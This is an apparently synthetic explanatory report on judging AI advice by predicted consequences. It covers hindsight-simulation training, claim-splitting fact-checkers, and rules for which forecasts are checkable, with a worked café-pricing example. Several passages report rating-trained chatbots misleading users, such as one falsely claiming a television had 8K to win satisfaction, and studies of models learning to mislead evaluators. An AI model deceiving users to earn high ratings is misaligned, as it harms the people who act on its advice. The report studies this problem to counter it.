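# Checking Predicted Consequences Claim by Claim, and Weighing What Cannot Be Checked

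## Judging advice by its predicted consequences

A consequence judgment is a verdict on an answer or action, based on a prediction of what will follow from it. People make such judgments whenever they call advice good because it will probably work out. AI researchers now also use them to train and assess language models. One model gives advice, and a consequence simulator, also a language model, predicts what will happen after someone acts on it. The advice is then marked good or bad based on that prediction.

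The consequences of a chatbot's advice matter because people act on it. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a model's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Yet the usual way of training a model to give advice takes no account of what happens to people afterwards.

### Training on human ratings

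The usual way is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first collect comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. They then fit a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score, so that the scores reproduce the raters' choices as closely as possible. Most use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer $w$ to answer $l$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

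$$P(w \succ l) = \frac{e^{r(w)}}{e^{r(w)} + e^{r(l)}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. Finally, developers adjust the language model until its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) does this by generating and scoring new answers during training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model on the stored comparisons, without a reward model.

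Truth and benefit affect this procedure only through the rater's opinion. If the rater gives that opinion before anyone has acted on the answer, it includes a forecast, and much of that forecast is based on the answer. A shopper who has just read that a television has 8K resolution expects to be pleased with it, whether or not the claim is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this expectation the foresight value of an interaction, and contrast it with the hindsight value, the sum of the benefits that the person's later actions actually bring. Training on early ratings raises foresight value, which a model can easily do by making the reader too optimistic.

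Developers have a practical reason to accept early ratings. *Position* (2026) notes that outcomes such as well-being arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, so training uses plentiful, immediate signals instead. But those signals can improve without any improvement in the long-term outcome. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a chatbot that sought a relationship with its users lifted their mood in the moment by 2.53 percentage points more than one that avoided it. The lift shrank from session to session and brought no gain in long-term psychosocial health. However, the experiment did not measure the quality of advice.

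Researchers disagree about how often training on ratings teaches a model to mislead. Wen and colleagues (2024) reported that a standard pipeline had made models more convincing to human evaluators without making them better at their tasks. A critique and partial replication, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, traces much of that result to the set-up. In the question-answering task, the scoring model never received the story the questions were about, and the answering model received a version so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases it could not have worked out the answer. With the full story, a newer model and revised prompts, training raised accuracy above 70%. A run with the newer model and the short stories also showed no misleading behaviour, though it learned almost nothing, so missing information is not the whole explanation. The replicators covered one setting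 and ran no human study. They accept that the incentive to mislead exists and note that it has already caused trouble in commercial systems optimised for ratings from users rather than hired annotators.

### Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to move the rating to a point after the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and exposing people to bad ones raises ethical problems, so they simulate the outcome instead. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), runs as follows in its main test, an online shop:

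1. A simulated customer, played by the language model Llama-3.1-70B, receives a requirement such as 8K resolution and questions the shop's chatbot, a much smaller model, about three options.
2. The customer reasons in writing and then chooses to buy option A, B or C, or to buy nothing.
3. The customer learns the outcome, for example whether the purchased item has the required feature.
4. The customer judges the service in the light of the outcome. Because training needs comparisons, the customer visits two shops and names the one with the better service.

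The comparison condition leaves out the third step. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each of two chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and set 1,000 of them aside for validation. They also varied how much of the outcome the customer learns, which is either a limited part ("partial hindsight") or all of it ("oracle hindsight").

Each option has eight features and a price, and a fixed rule scores the customer's choice. This score is called the true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item without the required feature scores −1. Buying an item with the feature scores 1 if the customer doesn't care about price; otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest item with the feature divided by the price paid. In one of the published dialogues, the customer needs 8K at the lowest price, and the shop offers A at $1,860 with 8K, B at $1,010 with no stated resolution,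 and C at $1,438 with 8K. Choosing C scores 1, and choosing A scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended B and falsely said it had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended C.

For Llama-2-7B the averages were these, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training method | When the customer rates | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
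|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | After oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they had insisted on, while rating the service close to the maximum. Hindsight removes most of that damage, but it does not produce a good shop assistant. The best of these chatbots scores 0.24, and a customer who never bought anything would score 0. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later tested the same rating-trained models and concluded that such training systematically increases indifference to truth.

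Liang and colleagues then ran a test with 200 people, recruited online, across ten shopping scenarios. Half read replies from a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half read replies from one trained on partial hindsight. The two groups were about equally satisfied at first, at 3.74 and 3.69 on a five-point scale. After buyers learned whether their item met the requirement, the first group's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for the first group and 0.43 for the second, and the regret rate, which reflects buyers' decisions to return the item, was 64% and 23%. These differences are large, and they come from people rather than from a model playing a customer. But the researchers assigned the participants' requirements and generated the replies in advance, so the evidence about the chatbots rests on replies for ten scenarios, however many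 people read them.

### Outcomes that are already in a table

Anyone with the shop's product list can compute true utility in this test. The list gives each product's price and marks each of the eight features as present, absent or unspecified, which allows 3⁸ = 6,561 possible descriptions of a product's features. Once the customer has chosen, one row of the list is enough to tell whether the choice was a mistake, and one division is enough to calculate how much the customer overpaid.

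The two versions of the paper describe the third step differently. In the January 2025 version, Liang and colleagues wrote that the system "provides ground truth information about the outcome", which amounts to looking the outcome up. In the June 2025 revision, a world model (their term for the consequence simulator) predicts the outcome. The utilities for partial hindsight on Llama-2-7B are identical in both versions, which suggests that both describe the same runs. The revision also tests a weaker simulator, in which the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model predicted the outcomes. Under PPO, true utility was then 0.12 instead of 0.18. The less accurate simulator still helped, but it still only had to predict an entry in a product list.

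In work published in a conference volume in July 2026, Liang and colleagues report similar gains for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. These settings use the same kind of grid, in which a restaurant's "ambiance" and "service quality" are each marked positive, negative or unspecified, whereas a real diner's evening depends on much that no listing contains. The method also improved scores on general tests of truthfulness, which have answer keys. These results are good evidence that showing raters a knowable outcome before they rate makes advice more honest, but almost no evidence about advice whose outcome nobody can look up, such as whether to leave a job or confront a relative.

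One failure the researchers published shows that the benefit of hindsight depends closely on what is checked. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight presented A as the only match, and the customer bought it, for a utility of about 0.81. Partial hindsight had covered only the purchased item, so training had done little to correct what the chatbot said about the alternatives.

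### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator should be good enough. A rater's forecast depends on the conversation, so the chatbot can shift it by choosing its words. Developers can prevent this with a simulator by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The chatbot's words then affect which action the customer takes, as they should, but not what the simulator predicts for that action. The simulator's errors are the same for every wording, so training cannot reward the chatbot for exploiting them through persuasion.

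This seems right about manipulation, but an error can be independent of the wording and still depend on the action. Suppose that option X works out for 30% of people and option Y for 50%, and that the simulator puts X at 60% in every conversation. Training will then reward the chatbot for steering people towards X, even though no chatbot influenced the simulator. An error that raised the forecasts for X and Y by the same amount would do no harm, since the comparisons depend only on differences. So the argument also requires that errors do not favour one course of action over another, which the design does not guarantee.

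The paper's formal result does not fill the gap, because it concerns a different error. It bounds what a rater loses by seeing only the first $N$ steps after the conversation instead of the whole future. The loss in a comparison is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst rewards possible in a single step and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight that each step carries relative to the one before. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 steps the bound is under 5% of the range between best and worst. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for someone who cares almost as much about later steps as about early ones, it is about 60 times that range and guarantees nothing. In either case the proof takes the steps that the rater does see to be accurate.

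*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports an experiment on a simulator that assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of pushing an object. A decision rule permits the push if the simulator's probability of a hazard is below a threshold. At first the hazard estimates were off by only 2.4 percentage points on layouts absent from its training. Further training on comparisons from a truthful judge moved 33 to 43 points of probability onto outcomes that could not occur, and the rule then blocked safe pushes, even though no adviser had manipulated anything. Training on the outcomes themselves instead kept the misplaced probability at or below 1.4 points.

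That remedy requires outcomes to train on, and in some settings they are available immediately. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the history and the current action, and trains it on the observation that actually came next. A computer terminal or a search engine returns that observation promptly. Simulators of people's lives lack such prompt feedback. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) links a simulated person's immediate actions to delayed outcomes across work and private life, but a real person's delayed outcomes become known, if anyone records them, long after the advice. Training with a poor simulated user can also be worse than training with none. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), an assistant trained without a simulated user beat every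 assistant trained with role-playing ones on a test in which each assistant wrote only the final response. A good simulated user can still be worth having. An assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulated user only matched the one trained without any on that test, but it did better in whole conversations with simulated users, whichever simulator played the user.

### The parts of a predicted consequence

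Even if nobody can vouch for a simulator's whole prediction, someone may be able to vouch for parts of it. Claim-checking systems already split ordinary text into single statements and check each one, and a predicted consequence can be checked the same way. Different kinds of evidence could confirm or refute different parts. Suppose an assistant advises a café owner to raise the price of a coffee from $3.00 to $3.50, and a simulator predicts that this will go well.

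| Component | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premise claim | A claim about the present or past on which the prediction rests; a search or a look at the records can check it now | The two nearest cafés charge $3.80 |
| Computed claim | A figure that follows by calculation from stated inputs | At 200 cups a day, the rise brings in $100 more a day |
| Causal link | A claim that one step leads to the next, supported at best by evidence from similar cases | Regulars will stay because the rivals cost more |
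| Resolvable outcome | A predicted event with a definition precise enough for later observation to settle it | Takings in March will exceed February's by at least 5% |
| Residual | The part of the judgment that no search or calculation can settle when someone makes it | Whether the regulars will resent the change, and whether that will matter to the owner |

The residual is whatever checking has left unsettled, so it overlaps with other rows. It includes the March takings until the end of March, and the causal link to the extent that evidence from other cafés leaves it open. Later observation settles some of the residual, but the regulars' resentment may never show up in any record. A correct calculation can also depend on a doubtful assumption. The $100 holds only if the café goes on selling 200 cups, which is the same causal link.

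In the shopping test, a premise claim (this television has 8K) and a computed claim (the price ratio) settled nearly everything, leaving almost no residual. A hindsight rating could therefore be as good as the product list behind it. People more often ask for advice about cases like the café owner's. In such cases it matters how much of a predicted consequence a judge can check when judging, and whether the judge should leave out the rest, give it less weight, assign it a probability, or wait.

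## How a predicted outcome is split into claims and checked

A judge who wants to check a prediction in parts can borrow a method from the checking of long chatbot answers. A long answer usually contains true statements and false ones, so a single verdict on the whole says little. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found about 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT's answers, and 40% of the sentences mixed pieces that an encyclopedia supported with pieces that it did not. Min and colleagues therefore judged each piece separately. Later systems mostly follow the same plan:

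1. Select the sentences that contain something checkable.
2. Replace pronouns with names and add missing context, so that each statement makes sense on its own.
3. Split the sentences into atomic claims.
4. Retrieve evidence for each claim, or run a calculation.
5. Give a verdict on each claim.
6. Combine the verdicts into a score.

Language models now do most of the splitting and checking. Developers designed these methods for ordinary statements of fact, such as where someone was born, and some of their choices give odd results on predictions.

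### Selecting sentences and splitting them

Min and colleagues tested biographies, because a biography consists almost entirely of checkable statements about one person. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A language model proposed a list of atomic facts for each biography, freelancers corrected the list, and other freelancers compared each fact with Wikipedia. This process cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which estimated the final scores with an error of less than 2%.

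The method works less well on other kinds of text. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE* that it leaves pronouns unresolved. One of its claims reads "His notable film credits include The Game", which cannot be checked without knowing who "his" refers to. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE; Wei and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by having a language model rewrite vague references after the splitting, and then discard claims irrelevant to the question. SAFE also replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, so the method could be used on almost any topic.

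SAFE still extracts nearly everything. Song and colleagues found "3.2 is a number" among its claims, as well as four overlapping claims about a single museum. Their own system, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as claims that describe a single event or state with enough detail, such as time and place, to identify the people and things involved. This excludes advice, fiction and personal opinion. VeriScore reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it, and replaces pronouns with what they refer to as it extracts claims. Three raters preferred SAFE's list to VeriScore's in only 26 of 360 judgments, but they had been told to prefer the list with the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce.

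A strict extractor can also miss things. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, measured how much, and proposed a system of their own called Claimify, which has three stages:

- **Selection** keeps the checkable part of a sentence and deletes the rest. From a sentence about a neutron star that spins at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it keeps the number and drops the adjective.
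- **Disambiguation** looks for sentences with more than one reading. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that each company did both, or that each did one. If the context doesn't settle the matter, Claimify discards the whole sentence.
- **Decomposition** writes out the separate claims and puts any context that it has inferred in square brackets.

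The first two stages run three times for each sentence, and the sentence goes forward only if at least two runs succeed. Metropolitansky and Larson compared the systems on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web.

| System | Sentences from which it extracted a claim | Checkable details it captured | Uncheckable details it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 98.7% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
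| VeriScore | 40.4% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 58.3% | 87.6% | 88.8% |

Human annotators found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences in the final sample. Claimify's developers made the comparison themselves and used the same language model, GPT-4o, to run the extractors and judge the details. Still, they agreed with 97% of its judgments in a sample they reviewed by hand, and the gaps between the systems are wide. SAFE includes most of the uncheckable content, and VeriScore misses nearly half of the content that can be checked.

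Claimify's selection stage also removes speculation, which not all other systems do. One sentence in the test named several threats to some organisms and added that they "may not survive much longer" without conservation. Claimify kept the claim about the threats and deleted the forecast. The same rule would delete a predicted consequence and keep only its premises.

Researchers also disagree about when to stop splitting. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, require an atomic claim to be indivisible, keep the original meaning, be verifiable and make sense without its context. Annotators applied these rules to 500 Chinese answers and produced 4,956 claims. A model Zhang and colleagues trained on part of this data reproduced the annotators' claims with an F1 score (explained below) of 41% when the wording had to match exactly,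 and 66% under a looser comparison. Metropolitansky and Larson doubt that indivisibility has a clear meaning. The statement that California and New York banned plastic bags splits into one claim for each state, but someone could also extract "California exists". The stopping point affects the score because the score depends on the number of claims.

Metropolitansky and Larson propose testing for missing context by adding it and seeing whether the verdict changes. Suppose a man defends government regulation in a podcast about electric cars, and the extractor writes only that he supports government regulations. A search may find him opposing regulation in healthcare, and the checker will then reject a claim that was accurate in context. When they ran this test with Google Search, the added context reversed the verdict for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and slightly more of VeriScore's. A checker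 should therefore expect roughly one verdict in nine to depend on how the extractor worded the claim.

Splitting a sentence into claims can also lose its most important part, such as a causal link. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory at a karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation without showing that one contributed to the other. Every causal link in a prediction has the same problem. The two events may be easy to check, but the claim that one will cause the other is either lost in the splitting or kept as a long claim that no search result addresses.

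### Searching for evidence

VeriScore enters each claim into Google unchanged and reads up to ten results. Song and colleagues had people do the same for 320 claims taken from several kinds of text. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. The other 42% were inconclusive, mostly because some part of the claim, or the connection between its parts, appeared in none of the results. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues grouped contradicted and inconclusive claims together as "unsupported", so a claim with that label is usually one for which the search found too little evidence.

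Other checkers do the opposite and count claims as true by default. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) evaluates chatbots' answers about politics and current events. Its extractor first collects everything that might be checkable, then keeps only claims that stand alone, are specific, contain one assertion and are faithful to the answer. The judge, a language model with web access, receives the date of the answer so that it does not penalise the answer for later events. It marks a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and counts all other claims as true, including those that are ambiguous or open to legitimate disagreement.

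These defaults matter little for well-documented facts but a great deal for predictions. Web pages are unlikely to report how many coffees a small café sells, and evidence available today cannot flatly contradict most statements about next year. VeriScore's rule would mark such claims as unsupported, while NewsBench's would mark them as true. A simulator could score close to 0% or close to 100% on the same forecasts, depending only on the convention. Applying these methods to predicted consequences therefore requires a separate "inconclusive" verdict.

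Some systems from 2026, unlike earlier ones, also decide case by case how much to split and search. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained a language model to run the whole check as one continuous process. The model lists the claims, groups those about the same person or thing, and rates its confidence in each. If it is highly confident about a whole group, it gives the verdicts without searching. Otherwise it runs a focused search for the group and writes a short note of the findings, which it can reuse for related claims. The main version needed about 3 searches per answer, compared with 16 to 107 for the earlier systems in the comparison.

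The verdicts improved only modestly. Zheng and colleagues scored them by macro-F1, which weights performance on supported and unsupported claims equally. Their system reached 73.4%, against 70.6% for the best earlier one. It still accepted 41.6% of the unsupported claims as supported, and 35.9% on a second test set with human labels. SAFE accepted 64.0% and 65.6% respectively. Because these rates are so high, "confirmed" in an automatic report should be read as "probably true". The decision to skip a search also relies on the model's own knowledge, which won't include facts such as last month's takings at a particular café.

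Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, avoid splitting where they can. Their system draws a graph of each sentence, in which the points are the people and things mentioned and the lines are the relations that the sentence states between them. If the graph is in one piece and no two points are more than three lines apart, the system judges the sentence whole. Otherwise it judges each relation separately, rewrites the unresolved ones as new claims and searches again. It checked about 18 units per answer, compared with 34 for VeriScore and 94 for SAFE. (Whether less splitting makes verdicts more accurate is a separate question, which needs controlled experiments.)

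In a version that judged relations separately in every sentence, the second search raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%. Reading twenty results instead of ten in a single search lowered the share from 16% to 11%. A more precise query seems to help more than a longer list of results, at least with the small model used in that test. But Wang and colleagues say that their method only partly handles broader causal inference, so the causal links in a prediction remain a weak point.

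### Checking numbers with queries and code

Many numerical claims have to be worked out from a dataset, so a search is the wrong tool for checking them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) calls these data claims and separates them from factual claims, which a checker can look up. To check a data claim, a language model usually translates it into a short program or a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Separate software runs the code, and the model compares the result with the claim.

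The second step matters because language models make arithmetic mistakes and some datasets are too large for a model to read. In *ClaimDB* (2026), a test of such systems, an average claim draws on 11 tables with 4.5 million records in total. The method in *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) first splits a claim into parts, then finds the right table for each part in a collection of international statistics and writes one query per part. If a query fails to run, the model gets up to three more attempts. Another call to a language model then combines the verdicts on the parts.

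*Evergreen* (2026) gives an example of such a query. To check that every branch of a restaurant chain has several complaints about service, the query groups customer reviews by branch, counts the service complaints in each group, and tests whether every count is at least two. A café owner's claim to have sold 200 coffees a day in March would need a similar query. It would add up the coffee sales in that month's till records, divide by the number of days, and compare the result with 200. Sometimes the right table is missing, so the prompts in *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) allow the verdict "not verifiable", but only after the model has examined the data.

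A correct query can still lead to a wrong statement. *DataSTORM* (2026) describes a system that writes research reports from databases, and one of its developers checked 50 of its figures by hand. For 94% of them, the query answered the right question, and the developer was unsure about the rest. But 10% of the figures did not match the table the query returned. The sample is small and only one person checked each figure, but the mistakes seem to have entered when the model put the query's result into words. A careful checker would inspect the query and also compare the final sentence with the query's output.

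Numerical claims without a dataset are much harder to check. For *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, V, Prabhu and Anand (2025) collected about 15,000 such claims from fact-checking websites and turned each into an average of 6.76 search queries. They excluded other fact-checkers' articles, and also any page published after the claim, since a checker working at the time could not have read it. Using the remaining evidence, a small classifier gave the right verdict on 65% of the claims, compared with 63% for a classifier given no evidence and 70% for one given the professional fact-checkers' explanations. The classifiers were of an older type, and current models would probably do better. Even so, the small gain from searching suggests that the inputs to a calculation are more useful for checking a predicted figure than a page of search results.

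### From verdicts to a score

Min and colleagues' score is the share of claims supported. For an answer $y$ that yields the set of atomic facts $A_y$, and a source of knowledge $C$ such as Wikipedia, it is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where the term in the sum equals 1 for a supported fact and 0 for any other. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over all the requests that it did not decline. In 2023 ChatGPT scored 58.3%. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

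The formula assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every fact is equally important. Min and colleagues state these assumptions and chose biographies and Wikipedia partly to satisfy them. The formula also measures only precision, the share of the model's stated facts that the source supports, so a model can get a perfect score by stating just one safe fact.

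SAFE came with a second measure, F1 at K, to correct this, and VeriScore uses it too. Let $S(y)$ be the number of supported claims in the answer, $|C_y|$ the total number of claims extracted from it, and $K$ the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. Then

$$P(y) = \frac{S(y)}{|C_y|}, \qquad R_K(y) = \min\left(\frac{S(y)}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K(y) = \frac{2\,P(y)\,R_K(y)}{P(y) + R_K(y)}$$

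and the score is 0 if no claim is supported. $P$ is precision and $R_K$ is recall, a measure of how much of a complete answer the model delivered. With $K = 20$, an answer with five claims, all of them supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so it scores 0.40. An answer with 30 claims, 20 of them supported, has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1, and scores 0.80.

The choice of $K$ strongly affects the score. Wei and colleagues based it on the lengths that people prefer, and *HalluLens* (2025) gives their results for $K = 64$ and $K = 178$. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with the lower value and 66.4 with the higher. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that comparison, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 at $K = 64$. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims that VeriScore extracts from all models' answers in each field, and they concede that the measure favours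 long answers. A consequence simulator scored this way could raise its score by adding easy facts about the present. Both measures also count a trivial claim as much as one on which the whole prediction depends.

### A worked example: the price of a coffee

This case and its figures are invented. A café sells 200 coffees a day at £3.00, and each costs £1.10 to make. An assistant advises the owner to charge £3.30. A consequence simulator assumes a price elasticity of −1.2, which means that sales fall by 1.2% for every 1% rise in price. It therefore predicts that the 10% price rise will reduce sales by 12%, to 176 coffees a day, and increase daily profit from £380.00 to £387.20. It also predicts that regulars will feel squeezed and that some will drift away within a year.

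| No. | Claim | Class | What would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The café sells 200 coffees a day | Premise claim | Till records |
| 2 | A coffee sells for £3.00 | Premise claim | The menu |
| 3 | A coffee costs the café £1.10 | Premise claim | Invoices |
| 4 | Daily profit is £380.00 | Computed claim | 200 × (£3.00 − £1.10) |
| 5 | The new price is 10% higher | Computed claim | £0.30 ÷ £3.00 |
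| 6 | The price elasticity is −1.2 | Causal link | Past price rises here or at similar cafés, or a trial |
| 7 | Sales will fall by 12% | Computed claim | 10% × 1.2, if claim 6 holds |
| 8 | The café will sell 176 coffees a day | Computed claim, and later a resolvable outcome | 200 × 0.88, if claim 6 holds; later, till records |
| 9 | Daily profit will be £387.20 | Computed claim, and later a resolvable outcome | 176 × (£3.30 − £1.10), if claim 6 holds; later, the accounts |
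| 10 | Regulars will feel squeezed | Residual | Nothing now; later, perhaps a survey |
| 11 | Some regulars will drift away within a year | Residual, and too vague to be a resolvable outcome | Loyalty-card records in a year's time, given a definition of "some" and "drift away" |

Suppose the owner's records confirm the first three claims. The five calculations are also correct, so a checker can confirm eight of the eleven claims, or 73%. But claims 7, 8 and 9 are correct only as arithmetic, because they take the elasticity as given. If the checker doesn't count them until someone has established claim 6, the same evidence gives a score of five out of eleven, or 45%. If the extractor instead deletes all statements about the future, only the first five claims are left, and the same evidence gives a score of 100%.

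None of these percentages tells the owner whether to raise the price, because that depends mainly on claim 6. If $e$ is the size of the elasticity without its minus sign, daily profit after the rise is

$$£2.20 \times 200 \times (1 - 0.10\,e) = £440 - £44\,e$$

This exceeds the present £380 only if $e$ is below about 1.36.

| Size of the elasticity | Coffees sold per day | Daily profit | Change |
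|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 184 | £404.80 | +£24.80 |
| 1.0 | 180 | £396.00 | +£16.00 |
| 1.2 | 176 | £387.20 | +£7.20 |
| 1.4 | 172 | £378.40 | −£1.60 |
| 1.6 | 168 | £369.60 | −£10.40 |

Evidence from other cafés would have to be very precise to separate 1.2 from 1.4, and the owner's customers may differ from theirs. Her own records of an earlier price rise would be better evidence, if she had changed nothing else at the time. The predicted gain also depends on how the fall in sales is calculated. The simulator multiplied the two percentages, which is the usual shortcut, but economists often assume that the elasticity stays constant throughout the price rise. Under that assumption, sales fall by only 10.8%, profit comes to about £392.45, and the gain is £12.45 instead of £7.20.

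Some premise claims also matter more than others. If the café sells 150 coffees a day, the predicted gain falls to £5.40 but is still a gain. An error in claim 3 could turn the gain into a loss, because "costs" has two meanings. The £1.10 should include only what the owner saves when she sells one coffee fewer, such as beans, milk and the cup. Suppose that 40p of it is a share of the rent and wages, which she pays in any case. She then saves only 70p on each lost sale, and the price rise loses her £2.40 a day. Checking invoices could confirm the £1.10 without revealing this problem. Claimify's disambiguation stage is also unlikely to flag it, because that stage looks for unclear references and grammar, and this sentence has neither.

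The remaining question is how many regulars the café would lose. At £3.30 it needs to sell about 172.7 coffees a day to earn the old £380, and the simulator predicts 176. Losing about 3.3 cups a day beyond the forecast would cancel the gain, so losing four regulars who each buy one coffee a day would be enough to wipe it out. If they leave gradually, the café still gains at first. If the losses build up evenly over twelve months, the café breaks even for the year when its daily sales end about 6.5 cups below the forecast.

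Claim 11 may also count some customers twice. If the elasticity was measured over a year, the 12% would already include regulars who leave months after the change, but a measurement over a few weeks would mostly miss them. The simulator gave no period, so a judge cannot tell whether to subtract these customers separately.

The owner could at least check claim 11 later if it were worded more exactly, for example as "Of the customers who bought a coffee on most weekdays this March, at least four will buy none next March". Loyalty-card records could show whether that happened. They would not show that the price drove the customers away, since people also move house and change jobs. To test that, the owner would need to compare the café with a similar one that had kept its price. If the regulars stay but resent the rise, the owner still has to decide how much their resentment should weigh against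 £7.20 a day.

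## Labelling studies: which statements about the future count as checkable

Before anyone checks a prediction about the café, an annotator or a language model has to decide whether evidence could settle it. Fact-checkers and researchers have written rules for this decision, mostly to sort political speech and chatbots' answers. The rules are largely the same for plain statements of present fact, such as a country's population, but they differ for forecasts.

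### Five written rules

During the 2015 UK election, the fact-checking charity Full Fact defined a claim as "an assertion about the world that can be checked". Volunteers needed more guidance, so *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) divides sentences into seven categories, developed with the charity's fact-checkers. Five count as claims: quantities in the past or present, correlation or causation, laws and rules, predictions, and a mixed group of other claims. The other two are personal experience, such as "I can't save for a deposit", which cannot be checked against public information, and sentences that contain no claim.

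As an example of a prediction, the annotators' guidance uses a sentence reporting a forecast by the IFS (the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute) that government policies will have cut school funding by 5%, after inflation, by 2019. The sentence makes three claims. Anyone can check immediately whether the institute made the forecast. The 5% fall is a resolvable outcome, but it could be checked only once the figures were available. The claim that government policies caused the fall is a causal link, which the figures alone would not establish. Annotators give each sentence only one category, so all three claims are labelled "prediction".

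Unlike Full Fact, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) discarded speculative claims when they built *AVERITEC*, a dataset of 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. They define speculative claims as unverifiable statements about future events or personal opinions. The projects' purposes explain much of the difference. Full Fact wanted a list of sentences for its staff to look into, and a fact-checker can usefully examine the grounds for a forecast. Schlichtkrull and colleagues wanted a verdict on every claim, but they restricted annotators to web pages published before the claim, so annotators could not find out how a forecast had turned out.

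Opinions raise a similar problem, because many of them contain facts. *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) counts a statement as a factual claim if it explicitly presents a verifiable fact, whatever opinion surrounds it. "I believe hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" therefore counts, because the claim about the drug can do harm with or without "I believe". The paper defines a fact as verifiable if the statement is specific enough to guide a fact-checker's search, and a forecast with a date and a number could pass that test. However, it also defines an opinion as a conclusion that someone draws from facts, and says that such conclusions are not universally verifiable. Most forecasts are also conclusions drawn from facts, so two careful annotators could label the same forecast differently.

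FactBench, a test of chatbots' long answers, treats speculation about the future as unverifiable unless the claim states a condition. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, reprint this rule as a prompt for a language model, which must judge the claim from its wording alone. In one of the prompt's examples, the claim that gold could become cheaper if people stopped wanting gold jewellery counts as verifiable, because the condition lets the model assess whether the claim is logical and plausible.

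Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, prompt a language model to leave out speculation and hypotheticals unless the text attributes them to someone. A statement of the form "X predicts Y" counts as verifiable even if Y is speculative, because it reports what X said.

### One forecast under all five rules

Suppose a simulator generates the forecast "The wholesale price of coffee will rise by 10% next year" for the café owner. The forecast could also be conditional ("If Brazil's harvest fails, the wholesale price of coffee will rise by 10% next year") or attributed to an invented bank ("Northgate Bank predicts that the wholesale price of coffee will rise by 10% next year"). The table applies each rule's published wording to the three versions.

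| Rule | Plain forecast | Forecast with a condition | Forecast with a named source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact | Checkable, as a prediction | Checkable, as a prediction | Checkable, as a prediction |
| AVeriTeC | Discarded as speculation | Discarded as speculation | Unclear |
| AFaCTA | Could go either way | Could go either way | Checkable, at least as a fact about the bank |
| FactBench | Not checkable | Checkable | Probably checkable, as a fact about the bank |
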